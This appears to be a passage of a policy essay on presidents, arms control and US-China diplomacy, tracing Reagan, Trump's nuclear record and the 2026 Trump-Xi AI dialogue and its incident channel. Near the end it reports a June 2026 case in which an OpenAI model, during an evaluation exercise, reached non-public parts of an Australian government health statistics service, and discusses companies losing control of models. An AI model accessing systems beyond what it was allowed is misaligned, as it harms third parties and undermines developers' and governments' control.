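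Of the fifteen major arms control agreements since 1945 on their list, Republican presidents signed nine and Democrats signed six. All nine Republican agreements eventually won approval, as did four of the Democratic ones. With so few cases, the difference in approval rates is not statistically significant. The table gives some of the votes.

| Agreement | President who signed it | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
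|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | None | – | – |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

The later votes suggest that party loyalty has become a bigger obstacle, at least for Democratic presidents. In the model, a senator who only wants to deny the other party a victory behaves like a more hawkish one, so the president has to concede more to get a treaty ratified.

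Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the old saying on the public in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In the spring of 2017, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about an imaginary President Richards, who faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027 (summarized in Mattes and Weeks 2018). They randomly assigned respondents to read that Richards was a hawk or a dove, and a Democrat or a Republican. Half then learned that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half that he had changed nothing.

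The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. When China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished both, but the dove more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove was still less popular. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they also saw a hawk who made one as a moderate.

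Respondents judged a fictional president's one-sided withdrawal, and a treaty that bound both sides might hurt a dove less politically. Still, the effect is large and the rival in the story was China, which suggests that a president with Trump's reputation for toughness could sell an AI agreement with Xi more easily than most Democrats could. Trump's wish for a Nobel Peace Prize may weaken that advantage. If senators think a president would gain from signing whether or not China complied, he is in the same position as the dove in the model, however tough he sounds.

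A reputation as a hawk can help a president win support for an agreement, but it doesn't make the president want one. Reagan deeply distrusted the Soviet government, but he was also horrified by nuclear weapons, and that horror made him willing to use his reputation to win support for arms control. A president who distrusts China but has no comparable fear of AI could win support for a deal but might never seek one.

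### The president and the computer film

Reagan's interest in nuclear danger extended to computers at least once. In June 1983 he watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly sets off a nuclear war. On 8 June he asked a room of officials and members of Congress whether anyone else had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether something like that could happen.

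According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". A series of studies and memoranda followed, and 15 months after asking his question Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and communications. The episode began with a film about an accidental nuclear war, and it shows a complete chain from a president's worry to a signed policy.

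In the film, a hacker breaks into a computer that cannot tell a game from a real war, and the computer tries to launch missiles to win. Reagan's question could have covered both dangers, but his officials addressed only the break-in. They had good reason to, since hackers could already get into government computers in 1983 and no machine could decide to start a war. The directive left out the danger from the computer itself, which is closer to what people now call loss of control.

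The directive also required nothing from Moscow. It told American agencies to protect their own systems and gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power over civilian computers and moved much of the responsibility elsewhere in 1987, the year Reagan signed the INF Treaty. Reagan had negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles but treated vulnerable computers as a problem for the United States to fix at home.

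## Trump's record on nuclear weapons

Reagan kept a diary, which lets historians compare his fear of nuclear war with the orders he gave. Trump has published nothing comparable, so the evidence about him is forty years of interviews and his actions in office. This evidence is enough to test the broad view's first premise, that the president truly fears catastrophe. It also shows whether the fear has been steady and whether it has led to anything, since a president could sincerely fear nuclear war and never reach an agreement.

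### What Trump has said since 1984

In November 1984 Lois Romano profiled Trump, then a 38-year-old property developer, for The Washington Post. He told her he wanted to negotiate with the Soviet Union over nuclear arms for the United States. He thought people were born with the ability to negotiate, and he said it would take him an hour and a half to learn everything about missiles, most of which he thought he knew already. Romano reported that Roy Cohn, his friend and lawyer, had advised him to use the interview to start acting on his concern. So he wanted publicity from the beginning, though few property developers would have chosen nuclear arms as a way to get it.

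Three years later Trump described a plan to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, for the magazine *Manhattan, Inc.*, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would reach an understanding and then use economic pressure to keep countries such as Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons. He already thought the strongest powers should deal with nuclear danger among themselves.

Trump's fullest early statement on nuclear weapons is in an interview with Glenn Plaskin that *Playboy* published in March 1990. He called nuclear war "the ultimate catastrophe" and compared it to an illness that people don't believe in until they get it. He thought it was stupid to assume that nobody would use the weapons just because everybody knew how destructive they were. He also said that as president he would trust neither the Russians nor America's allies, and would keep "a huge military arsenal". Reagan's reaction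 to *The Day After* similarly combined fear of nuclear war with support for a strong arsenal.

The early interviews are better evidence of Trump's sincerity than anything he has said as president. He had shown some interest in politics by 1990, but he was not running for office and had no summit to promote. The interviews also show that, despite his fear of nuclear war, he never wanted fewer American weapons. He told the television host Mika Brzezinski "Let it be an arms race" in December 2016, when he was president-elect.

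Trump returned to the subject in February 2025, soon after his second inauguration. He told reporters that there was "no reason for us to be building brand new nuclear weapons" when the existing ones could destroy the world many times over, according to an AFP article in Hong Kong's The Standard. He also suggested a summit on the subject with Xi and Putin, which he got 21 months later. AFP found that he dwelt on the power of nuclear weapons in almost every speech, with the awe of a man who grew up during the Cold War. Yet his government went on building new missiles, submarines and bombers. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years.

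### Treaties and summits in the first term

Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed. He had a serious reason. The Obama administration had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, and by 2018 America's NATO allies agreed that Russia was breaking it. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned. In his State of the Union address in February 2019, Trump said that he might negotiate a different agreement that included China and others, and that otherwise the United States would outspend everyone. The withdrawal took effect that August, and sixteen days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Trump never reached the wider agreement he had suggested.

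In 2020 Trump also withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. His administration complained that Russia restricted some of the flights. But the treaty did not limit weapons, and American satellites could see more than the aircraft could. Its main value was that smaller allies without satellites could check on Russia for themselves. A president worried about a war starting by mistake would normally want more such openness.

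New START was then the only remaining treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and it was due to expire in February 2021. Trump wanted to replace it with an agreement that also included China. His envoy, Marshall Billingslea, invited China to talks in Vienna in June 2020, and when its delegates did not come, he published a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. By October the administration was seeking a deal with Russia alone, in which both countries would extend New START for a year and freeze their total numbers of warheads. Russia accepted the freeze in principle, but the two sides had not agreed on how to verify it when Trump lost the election. The Biden administration then extended the treaty for five years without a freeze.

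The proposed warhead freeze was more ambitious than its reception suggested, because it would have covered warheads in storage, which no American-Russian treaty has ever limited. But Trump's negotiators spent much of the year trying unsuccessfully to bring China into the talks, and began serious bargaining with Russia only in the last months of his term.

Trump spent far more of his own time on North Korea. In 2017 he threatened it with "fire and fury like the world has never seen". He then met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore in June 2018, in Hanoi in February 2019 and on the border between the two Koreas in June 2019. In Singapore Kim promised to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. The two governments did not agree on what "denuclearisation" required, and the Hanoi summit ended early because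 Kim wanted relief from most economic sanctions in exchange for closing one nuclear complex. North Korea kept its weapons and built more.

It is hard to say whether these meetings made war less likely. Kim tested no nuclear weapons or long-range missiles in 2018 or 2019, a real change from 2017, when some American officials had thought war was quite possible. But Trump had helped to create the crisis that his diplomacy relieved. He also followed his preferred method at the summits, meeting Kim first and leaving officials to look for terms afterwards. This meant that he and Kim had no draft terms to return to, as Reagan and Gorbachev had with the zero option after Reykjavik.

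### Testing, Golden Dome and the end of New START

On 30 October 2025, minutes before he met Xi in South Korea, Trump posted that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. The announcement could have meant resuming explosive tests, or only conducting more missile test flights, which the United States already carried out. Three days later the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, whose department looks after the warheads, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In a television interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that the United States would test too.

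Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AFP that Trump might be using the "madman" approach of frightening rivals into a deal. Nixon had tried something similar with his 1969 nuclear alert. Kimball still called the statement irresponsible and dangerous, because a rival may respond to an ambiguous threat by preparing its own tests. Trump had already used the fear of nuclear war that summer, when he announced that he was moving two submarines in response to threats from Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president.

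Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump ordered in January 2025, is closer to Reagan's thinking. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, and Trump initially priced it at $175 billion. When he presented it that May, he said it would finish the job Reagan had started. Someone who fears a nuclear attack has an obvious reason to want a shield. But Trump was also asking China and Russia to reduce their arsenals, and a shield gives them a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. The two governments jointly condemned the project as destabilising before he had settled on a design.

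Trump's handling of New START is the best test of how much he valued existing limits. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning those mounted on long-range missiles or counted against heavy bombers. It also provided for up to 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. Before Trump returned to office, inspections had already stopped at the start of the pandemic in 2020, and Putin had suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, while promising to respect the limits on numbers.

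The treaty could not be extended again, but in September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but he never made an agreement. In January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires," and said he would make a better deal. The treaty expired on 5 February, leaving the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century, as the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) noted.

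Accepting Putin's offer would have required no Senate vote and no change to American forces, and Trump could have kept negotiating for something better. There were respectable arguments against it. The offer did not restore inspections, and some American strategists wanted to be free to put more warheads on existing missiles because China's arsenal was growing. But these arguments concern the balance of forces, and a president whose first concern was the danger of nuclear war would probably have taken the extra year.

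### The proposal to Xi in May 2026

Three months later, Trump talked to Xi about a three-way agreement during a state visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The Associated Press reported that he wanted the United States, Russia and China to sign a pact capping each country's nuclear warheads. He told reporters on the flight home that he had received a "very positive response", but that he didn't want to say anybody had committed to anything.

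The most careful reconstruction is *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026), an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine. Davenport found few details of the plan. Trump called it "denuclearization" and rejected a reporter's suggestion that it was an extension of New START that included China. Officials had done at least some preparation. On 29 April Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, had told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals for first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. But diplomats told the magazine that they could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal.

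Under Yeaw's first steps, a government could share more information about its weapons or give notice of missile launches without giving up any warheads. With Trump's cap, the number chosen determines which countries have to make concessions. The table shows roughly what three simple versions of a cap would mean, given that China has about 600 warheads and the United States and Russia each have 5,000 or more.

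| Type of cap | United States and Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all, at 600 | Each gives up about 88% of its warheads | Stops growing |
| The same for all, at 5,000 | Each makes a small cut | May add about 4,400 warheads |
| Each country frozen at its present level | No cut | Accepts an arsenal about an eighth the size of the others |

Only the first of these resembles denuclearisation, and neither Washington nor Moscow has shown willingness to go that far. The second would permit the Chinese build-up that American officials want to stop. The third is the easiest for Washington to propose, but Beijing would find it the hardest to accept because China has always argued that countries with much larger arsenals should cut first. All three would also require inspectors to count warheads in storage, which New START did not require.

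Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his 15 May statement on the visit, Davenport reports. He announced that the two presidents had agreed on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that covers trade and politics as much as weapons. The White House used the same phrase in its fact sheet two days later. It also reported agreement that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its weapons, but the Chinese statements confirmed neither point. Trump may well have mistaken a polite reply from Xi for interest. He described the conversation as a beginning and noted that he and Xi might meet four times in 2026.

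He gave Xi something else to bargain over. After the visit, Trump said he was holding back a large sale of weapons to Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". China had broken off nuclear risk talks with the Biden administration in July 2024 because of such sales, so a delay could help persuade Beijing to resume talks. It could also teach Beijing that it can demand concessions in return for attending.

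### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Before the three-way meeting, a White House official told NPR that the administration did not expect an agreement and saw the meeting as an "entry point" for talks on reducing nuclear stockpiles (*Trump heads to Asia to meet with Xi and Putin*, 2026). Another official said it was time for China to "step up to the adult table". Edgard Kagan, a former American ambassador, told NPR that China might resist even a conversation, because once Xi had taken part in one three-way discussion of nuclear weapons, he would find it much harder to refuse the next.

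Trump still insisted on making nuclear arms control a central topic, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). In his opening remarks, he said the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss cutting the number of nuclear weapons and reducing the risk of their use. ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026) quotes him calling the weapons' power "unbelievable, unthinkable" and admitting that giving them up was not easy. He then defended his war with Iran as part of the same effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He had wanted great powers to police other countries since 1987, though at that time he proposed economic pressure rather than bombing.

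The other two leaders had different priorities. Xi called for every effort to prevent nuclear war and for respect for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, The Straits Times reported, but in those remarks he did not mention reducing arsenals. His four points on how major countries should treat one another were mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, win-win cooperation and dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). Putin proposed an agenda of economic ties, food and energy security, regional conflicts, terrorism and organised crime. The agenda, as reported in *Такого не ожидали* (Мишина and Катков, 2026) for the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, did not include nuclear arms or AI.

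Trump, Putin and Xi met for about an hour and a half, according to MK and Zahra H (2026), in *APEC Summit LIVE*. If divided equally, that gave each leader thirty minutes, including time for interpretation. This left little room for detail on nuclear weapons, since specialists can spend a week on how to count the warheads on one type of missile. The leaders also had other subjects to discuss. A White House official had told NPR that Ukraine was not meant to come up, but Trump said at the start that they would discuss the war there and that he and Putin had already spent a long time on it. Putin later listed Ukraine, the Middle East, the Korean peninsula, United Nations reform, freedom of shipping and the spread of nuclear weapons among the topics, according to РИА Новости's *Путин подвел итоги встречи с Трампом и Си Цзиньпином* (2026).

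Trump had opened the meeting by asking for fewer weapons and less risk, but the joint declaration that Xinhua published included only the request for less risk. Its sentence saying that nobody can win a nuclear war repeated one that the leaders of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and Russia, had issued in January 2022. Seven weeks after that earlier statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons there.

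The promised dialogue on nuclear risks matters more than the slogan. China had refused for years to discuss nuclear weapons in a three-way format, and Xi has now agreed to a text that promises such talks. If Kagan is right about precedents, that is a modest success for Trump. It would be a larger one if the text included a date, a list of officials or a first subject.

The three governments described the result differently. Wang said they would keep coordinating at working level and had established a "new paradigm" for relations among major powers, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin was less enthusiastic, conceding that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. РИА Новости reported that he hoped for a continuation and spoke of mutual understanding, "if not an agreement",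 on several key matters. Trump told NBC that the summit had been a 12 on a scale of zero to ten.

Kimball welcomed the line on nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the summit a historic embarrassment and a betrayal. He objected mainly to Trump's closeness to two adversaries, but his criticism matters for arms control because a treaty would need Democratic votes. The leaders can next follow up at the Group of 20 summit, which Trump is hosting in Florida in December 2026. Reuters expected Xi to attend, and Putin said he would consider it.

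### Whether the three leaders discussed AI

At his press conference after the trilateral meeting in Shenzhen, Putin said that AI brings both opportunities and threats and that the three of them had talked about this, according to *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes him at greater length, saying that everyone broadly agreed on the need to watch certain uses of AI so that they don't threaten security. He doesn't say which uses or who brought them up.

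Both reports draw on the same press conference, so they count as one source. Putin also had a motive to present Russia as a full participant in discussions that the United States and China had mostly been having without it. But Trump and Xi could easily have contradicted him, and a vague exchange of this kind is plausible in a meeting that moved from prepared statements to free discussion.

The declaration does not mention AI, but this is weak evidence against him, because it does not mention Ukraine either, and Trump himself said that Ukraine was up for discussion. ПРАЙМ's *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026) reported that a week later Putin told a conference in Russia that international cooperation on AI, including its social uses, had been a focus in Shenzhen. That remark was about the wider Asia-Pacific summit, which many other leaders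 attended, so it does not confirm his account of the three-way meeting.

AI therefore probably came up among the three leaders, briefly and in general terms. According to Reuters, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that "guardrails" were good, but he did not include Putin in that agreement.

This gives the broad view only a little support. Trump had pressed for the meeting because of nuclear weapons, and nothing in Putin's remarks indicates that Trump connected them with AI. The declaration's fourth point could easily have made the connection by promising that people, not AI, would control nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 and Trump's own officials had repeated in May. The leaders may have left this out because Russia objected, since it had voted against the UN resolution on the subject a year earlier. Or perhaps nobody suggested it, which would be stronger evidence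 against both the broad and narrow views.

### Fear, deals and inconsistency

Kimball, who has followed Trump's nuclear policy closely and criticised much of it, believes the concern is real. "It's been on his mind since the 80s," he told AFP. "He wants to solve this issue." Trump's early interviews support this. In 1990 Trump described nuclear war in almost the same tone as he did in Shenzhen 36 years later, and few of his other political opinions have lasted as long.

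Trump's choices reflect both fear of nuclear war and a liking for big deals. A president moved by fear alone would value dull measures that make war a little less likely, such as inspections, surveillance flights or another year of existing limits. Trump has shown little interest in these. He has instead pursued large, new agreements that would be his own and that he could negotiate in person with other leaders. His liking for big deals explains why he dismissed treaties that his predecessors had negotiated, why he insisted on including China when only Russia was ready to talk, and why he enjoyed the meetings with Kim so much. It also fits his wish, as a young developer, to be the nuclear negotiator before he had learned the subject.

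Trump could have sought a historic deal on almost anything, so wanting one does not explain why he has kept returning to the subject of nuclear weapons for four decades, including years when nobody was offering him a negotiation. Most likely, he both finds the weapons horrifying and thinks the remedy is a bargain that only he can strike.

Kimball also called Trump's approach "incoherent, inconsistent" and said his team was not built or managed to follow through on his best intentions. The inconsistency is mostly in Trump's means, so it is weak evidence against his sincerity. His opinion of nuclear war has hardly changed, while his policy has swung between threats and invitations, sometimes on the same day. Some of that may be deliberate pressure, but it has not produced a treaty, which makes it harder to credit as a strategy.

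Trump's concern about nuclear war has not so far produced a new arms control treaty. When he first took office in January 2017, the INF Treaty, Open Skies and New START were all in force. The United States has since withdrawn from the first two, and New START has expired. Russia shares much of the blame, because it violated the INF Treaty and suspended its participation in New START. Trump has replaced none of the three, and the closest he has come to a three-way agreement with Russia and China is the promise of talks he obtained in Shenzhen.

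The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. Trump seems to have feared nuclear war for a long time, but this fear has made him want summits much more than specific terms. If he came to fear AI in the same way, he would probably raise it with Xi in person and then say publicly that the conversation had gone very well. Whether anything followed would depend partly on whether he was willing to accept a small agreement while waiting for a major one.

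## What presidents have agreed with China about AI

If Trump feared AI as he fears nuclear weapons, he would probably raise it with Xi in person. The two met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, and AI came up each time. Trump's remarks and the two governments' published accounts help test the second and third premises of the broad view, which are that the president fears destruction on a nuclear scale whatever its cause, and that he believes AI could cause it. Joe Biden is a useful comparison because he said he feared both nuclear war and AI, and he negotiated with Xi about AI.

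### A year and a day under Biden

In October 2022, after Putin had hinted at using nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Biden told Democratic donors that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis. His worry about AI seems to have come from other sources, including advisers who showed him what chatbots and fake images could do, and a *Mission: Impossible* film he watched at Camp David in 2023, in which the villain is an AI that nobody controls. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden plenty more to worry about. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order requiring the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Like Reagan's directive after *WarGames*, the order did not require anything of a rival government.

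Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between their governments. They did not pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, although press reports had predicted that they would. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* argued that the talks could achieve lasting progress if the two sides stuck to a few concrete issues, but might otherwise become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

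The talks opened in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. According to Project Syndicate, American officials raised concerns only about China's actual and potential misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. In its readout, published by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, China called the exchange professional and constructive and said it wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation. Geopolitechs inferred from the two delegations that Washington wanted a specialist discussion of AI safety, while Beijing saw the talks as part of the wider relationship, like talks on climate change. According to China-US Focus, the talks ended without a joint statement or any concrete decision.

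China and the US agreed to hold a second round of talks when Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, visited Beijing that August, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round never took place under Biden.

The main commitment Biden and Xi made was that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They affirmed this in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, a year and a day after Woodside, and both governments published it. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had helped prepare for the commitment, and Brookings (2025) held a panel on the principle's origins two months after the Lima meeting.

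The Lima statement was the first in which the two countries jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. It set no date for further talks, and on conventional weapons the two countries agreed only on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States had already promised human control on its own in 2022, so a year of diplomacy obtained China's agreement to existing American policy.

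Biden's record shows that a president with broad concerns about AI can still end up with a narrow agreement, so the terms he gets are not a reliable guide to what he fears. At Woodside, Biden discussed the risks of advanced AI in general. By Lima, the only firm commitment was about nuclear weapons, though Biden had given no sign of worrying less about the other risks.

### What Trump has said about AI's dangers

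As a candidate in 2024, Trump sounded worried about AI. In a Fox Business interview that February, he called it perhaps the most dangerous thing out there because it had no real solution, and gave the example of a fake video in which he appeared to promote a product. On podcasts he called "super-duper AI" "alarming" and "scary", according to Firstpost's *AI Singularity might take place under Trump presidency, AI experts are worried* (2024). In one conversation he mentioned people who say AI will take over the human race, but he did not say whether he agreed.

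The danger he described in his own words was deception. Even his worst case, in which a deepfake starts a nuclear war, requires someone to make the fake and someone else to believe it, not an AI that has its own aims or escapes human control.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That September, in a speech to the UN General Assembly, he called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and said his administration would build an AI system to verify that they had. The proposal addressed a real problem, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, but he did not explain how the system would work. He added that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous. In the same part of the speech, he said that nuclear weapons were even worse than biological ones, and so powerful that using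 them might end the world.

This speech is the best evidence for the second premise. Trump described pathogens and nuclear weapons as similar dangers and wanted other countries to help him address both. He had been president during a pandemic, which may have made it easy for him to imagine disease as a catastrophe. But he presented AI mainly as a way to catch people who made biological weapons.

By September 2026, warnings about AI were much louder, and many came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Amodei also announced a precautionary slowdown in development, ABC News reported, and Altman scaled back OpenAI's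 work.

Trump almost certainly knew about this, and he rejected it. He complained of a "sick conspiracy" that he said was meant to help China win, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States win. On a visit to Ireland that month, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report published after the Washington summit, noted that he had repeatedly dismissed such fears.

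His tone changed somewhat in November. On the 20th, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". A LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*, took its title from another of his remarks, "It may be too super." Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so he may have been joking about a name he had chosen himself. He may also have meant that the technology could go too far, which would be a real departure from what he had said in September. One short remark is not enough to tell, especially as he had argued against international rules the day before.

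None of these statements compares the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons. Sanders and many scientists have made that comparison, and Berkowitz notes that some people liken the new AI channel with China to the Cold War "red telephone". Trump has connected the two subjects differently, by raising dangers in which nuclear weapons, rather than AI itself, would kill people. He has imagined AI setting off a nuclear war, and in May 2026 he included nuclear weapons among the areas where AI might need guardrails.

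So the second premise has some support, but the third has much less. Trump seems to accept that AI could help people cause a catastrophe with weapons that already frighten him. But he has denied that AI could cause human extinction, while the people who build it were telling him it could.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what a president believes. Investment in AI supports the American stock market and much of the country's growth, so any president has a reason to sound relaxed about AI's risks. A president who was privately worried might still send officials to negotiate.

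### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's second term began without any AI talks with China. He met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, and China's account of the meeting listed AI as a possible area of cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious disease, but no agreement on AI followed.

The subject became more prominent at the Beijing summit of May 2026, where the two sides discussed guardrails. Afterwards China announced a new AI dialogue between the governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent spoke of his protocol on non-state actors. But nobody signed anything, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, and four months later the AI chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not shipping.

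That headline was a little unfair, because the dialogue did begin. On 21 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during consultations on trade and economic issues. In diplomatic language, "candid" usually means the two sides disagreed. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating a channel for reporting AI incidents. Roytburg called these talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they were only the first under Trump.

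At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi proposed that the two governments continue their dialogue, exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and work together to prevent its misuse.

The published outcome includes the first two of Xi's proposals almost word for word, but not the commitment on misuse. This is surprising, because keeping AI from terrorists had been Bessent's priority in Beijing, and most people expected the two governments to agree on it easily. Neither government has explained the omission. They may have thought that the word "risks" covered misuse, or that a promise to prevent it would raise awkward questions about the open models that Chinese companies release.

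### The September texts side by side

The Washington agreement is the only one between Trump and Xi on AI that both governments have published in matching terms. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese text followed the next day. The table compares the AI content of the two texts.

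| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
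| Term for the technology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" |

The two texts agree on all practical points, though the American deadline is slightly looser because it also allowed a meeting in October. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments count the talks earlier that week as part of the dialogue.

The United States and China differ over what to call the technology. China's Foreign Ministry said on 26 September that it respected Trump's term, "super intelligence", and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but this was a polite way of not adopting it. The disagreement matters less because neither government has defined its own term. Without definitions, the dialogue could cover anything from faulty chatbots to systems far beyond human ability, and each side can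 focus on the part that suits it.

Neither passage limits what a country may build or mentions military AI. Xi had told Trump that AI should always remain under human control, but the agreed language omits that principle too. The negotiators wrote much more precise terms on other subjects, where both sides knew what they wanted. For example, the White House announced that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

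Wu also reported that the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it would be an obvious place to address incidents such as a drone ship ramming another country's vessel. Agreeing to sign a memorandum is a weaker commitment than signing it. Analysts cited by CBS News still thought such steps were important because they create working groups that can keep disputes from growing.

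### A channel for incidents that nobody has defined

The incident channel is the most concrete agreement any American president has made with China about AI. Bessent said in November that it should let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving one of its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel, or what a country should do after receiving a warning.

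An episode from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the channel had existed, Washington would have had to warn Beijing under a rule that covered any model acting outside its developer's control, but not under a rule limited to incidents that harmed the other country, because the service was Australian and the damage was small.

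If the American model had broken into a Chinese government network, Chinese officials might reasonably have taken it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. He argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

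This is also where the channel could be most useful. A quick message admitting that a company had lost control of its model, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. But Washington would first have to know about the escape, which depends on what the company notices and reports. It would also have to reveal a weakness to its main rival. And Beijing would have to believe the message, even though a country that had deliberately launched a cyberattack would have good reason to send the same one. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could slow even those.

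The Cold War precedents were much more specific. The 1963 hotline agreement named the cities through which the cable would run and included a backup radio link, and the line was working ten weeks after the signing. The agreement did not specify when to use the line, but a head of government in a nuclear crisis would almost certainly have known. In 1971 Nixon's government signed a separate agreement on nuclear accidents. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The two governments had used the hotline for eight years by then, so the lack of a definition in the AI channel's first two months is not damning. Still, an AI incident may be harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion, because it may look like an ordinary software fault for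 days.

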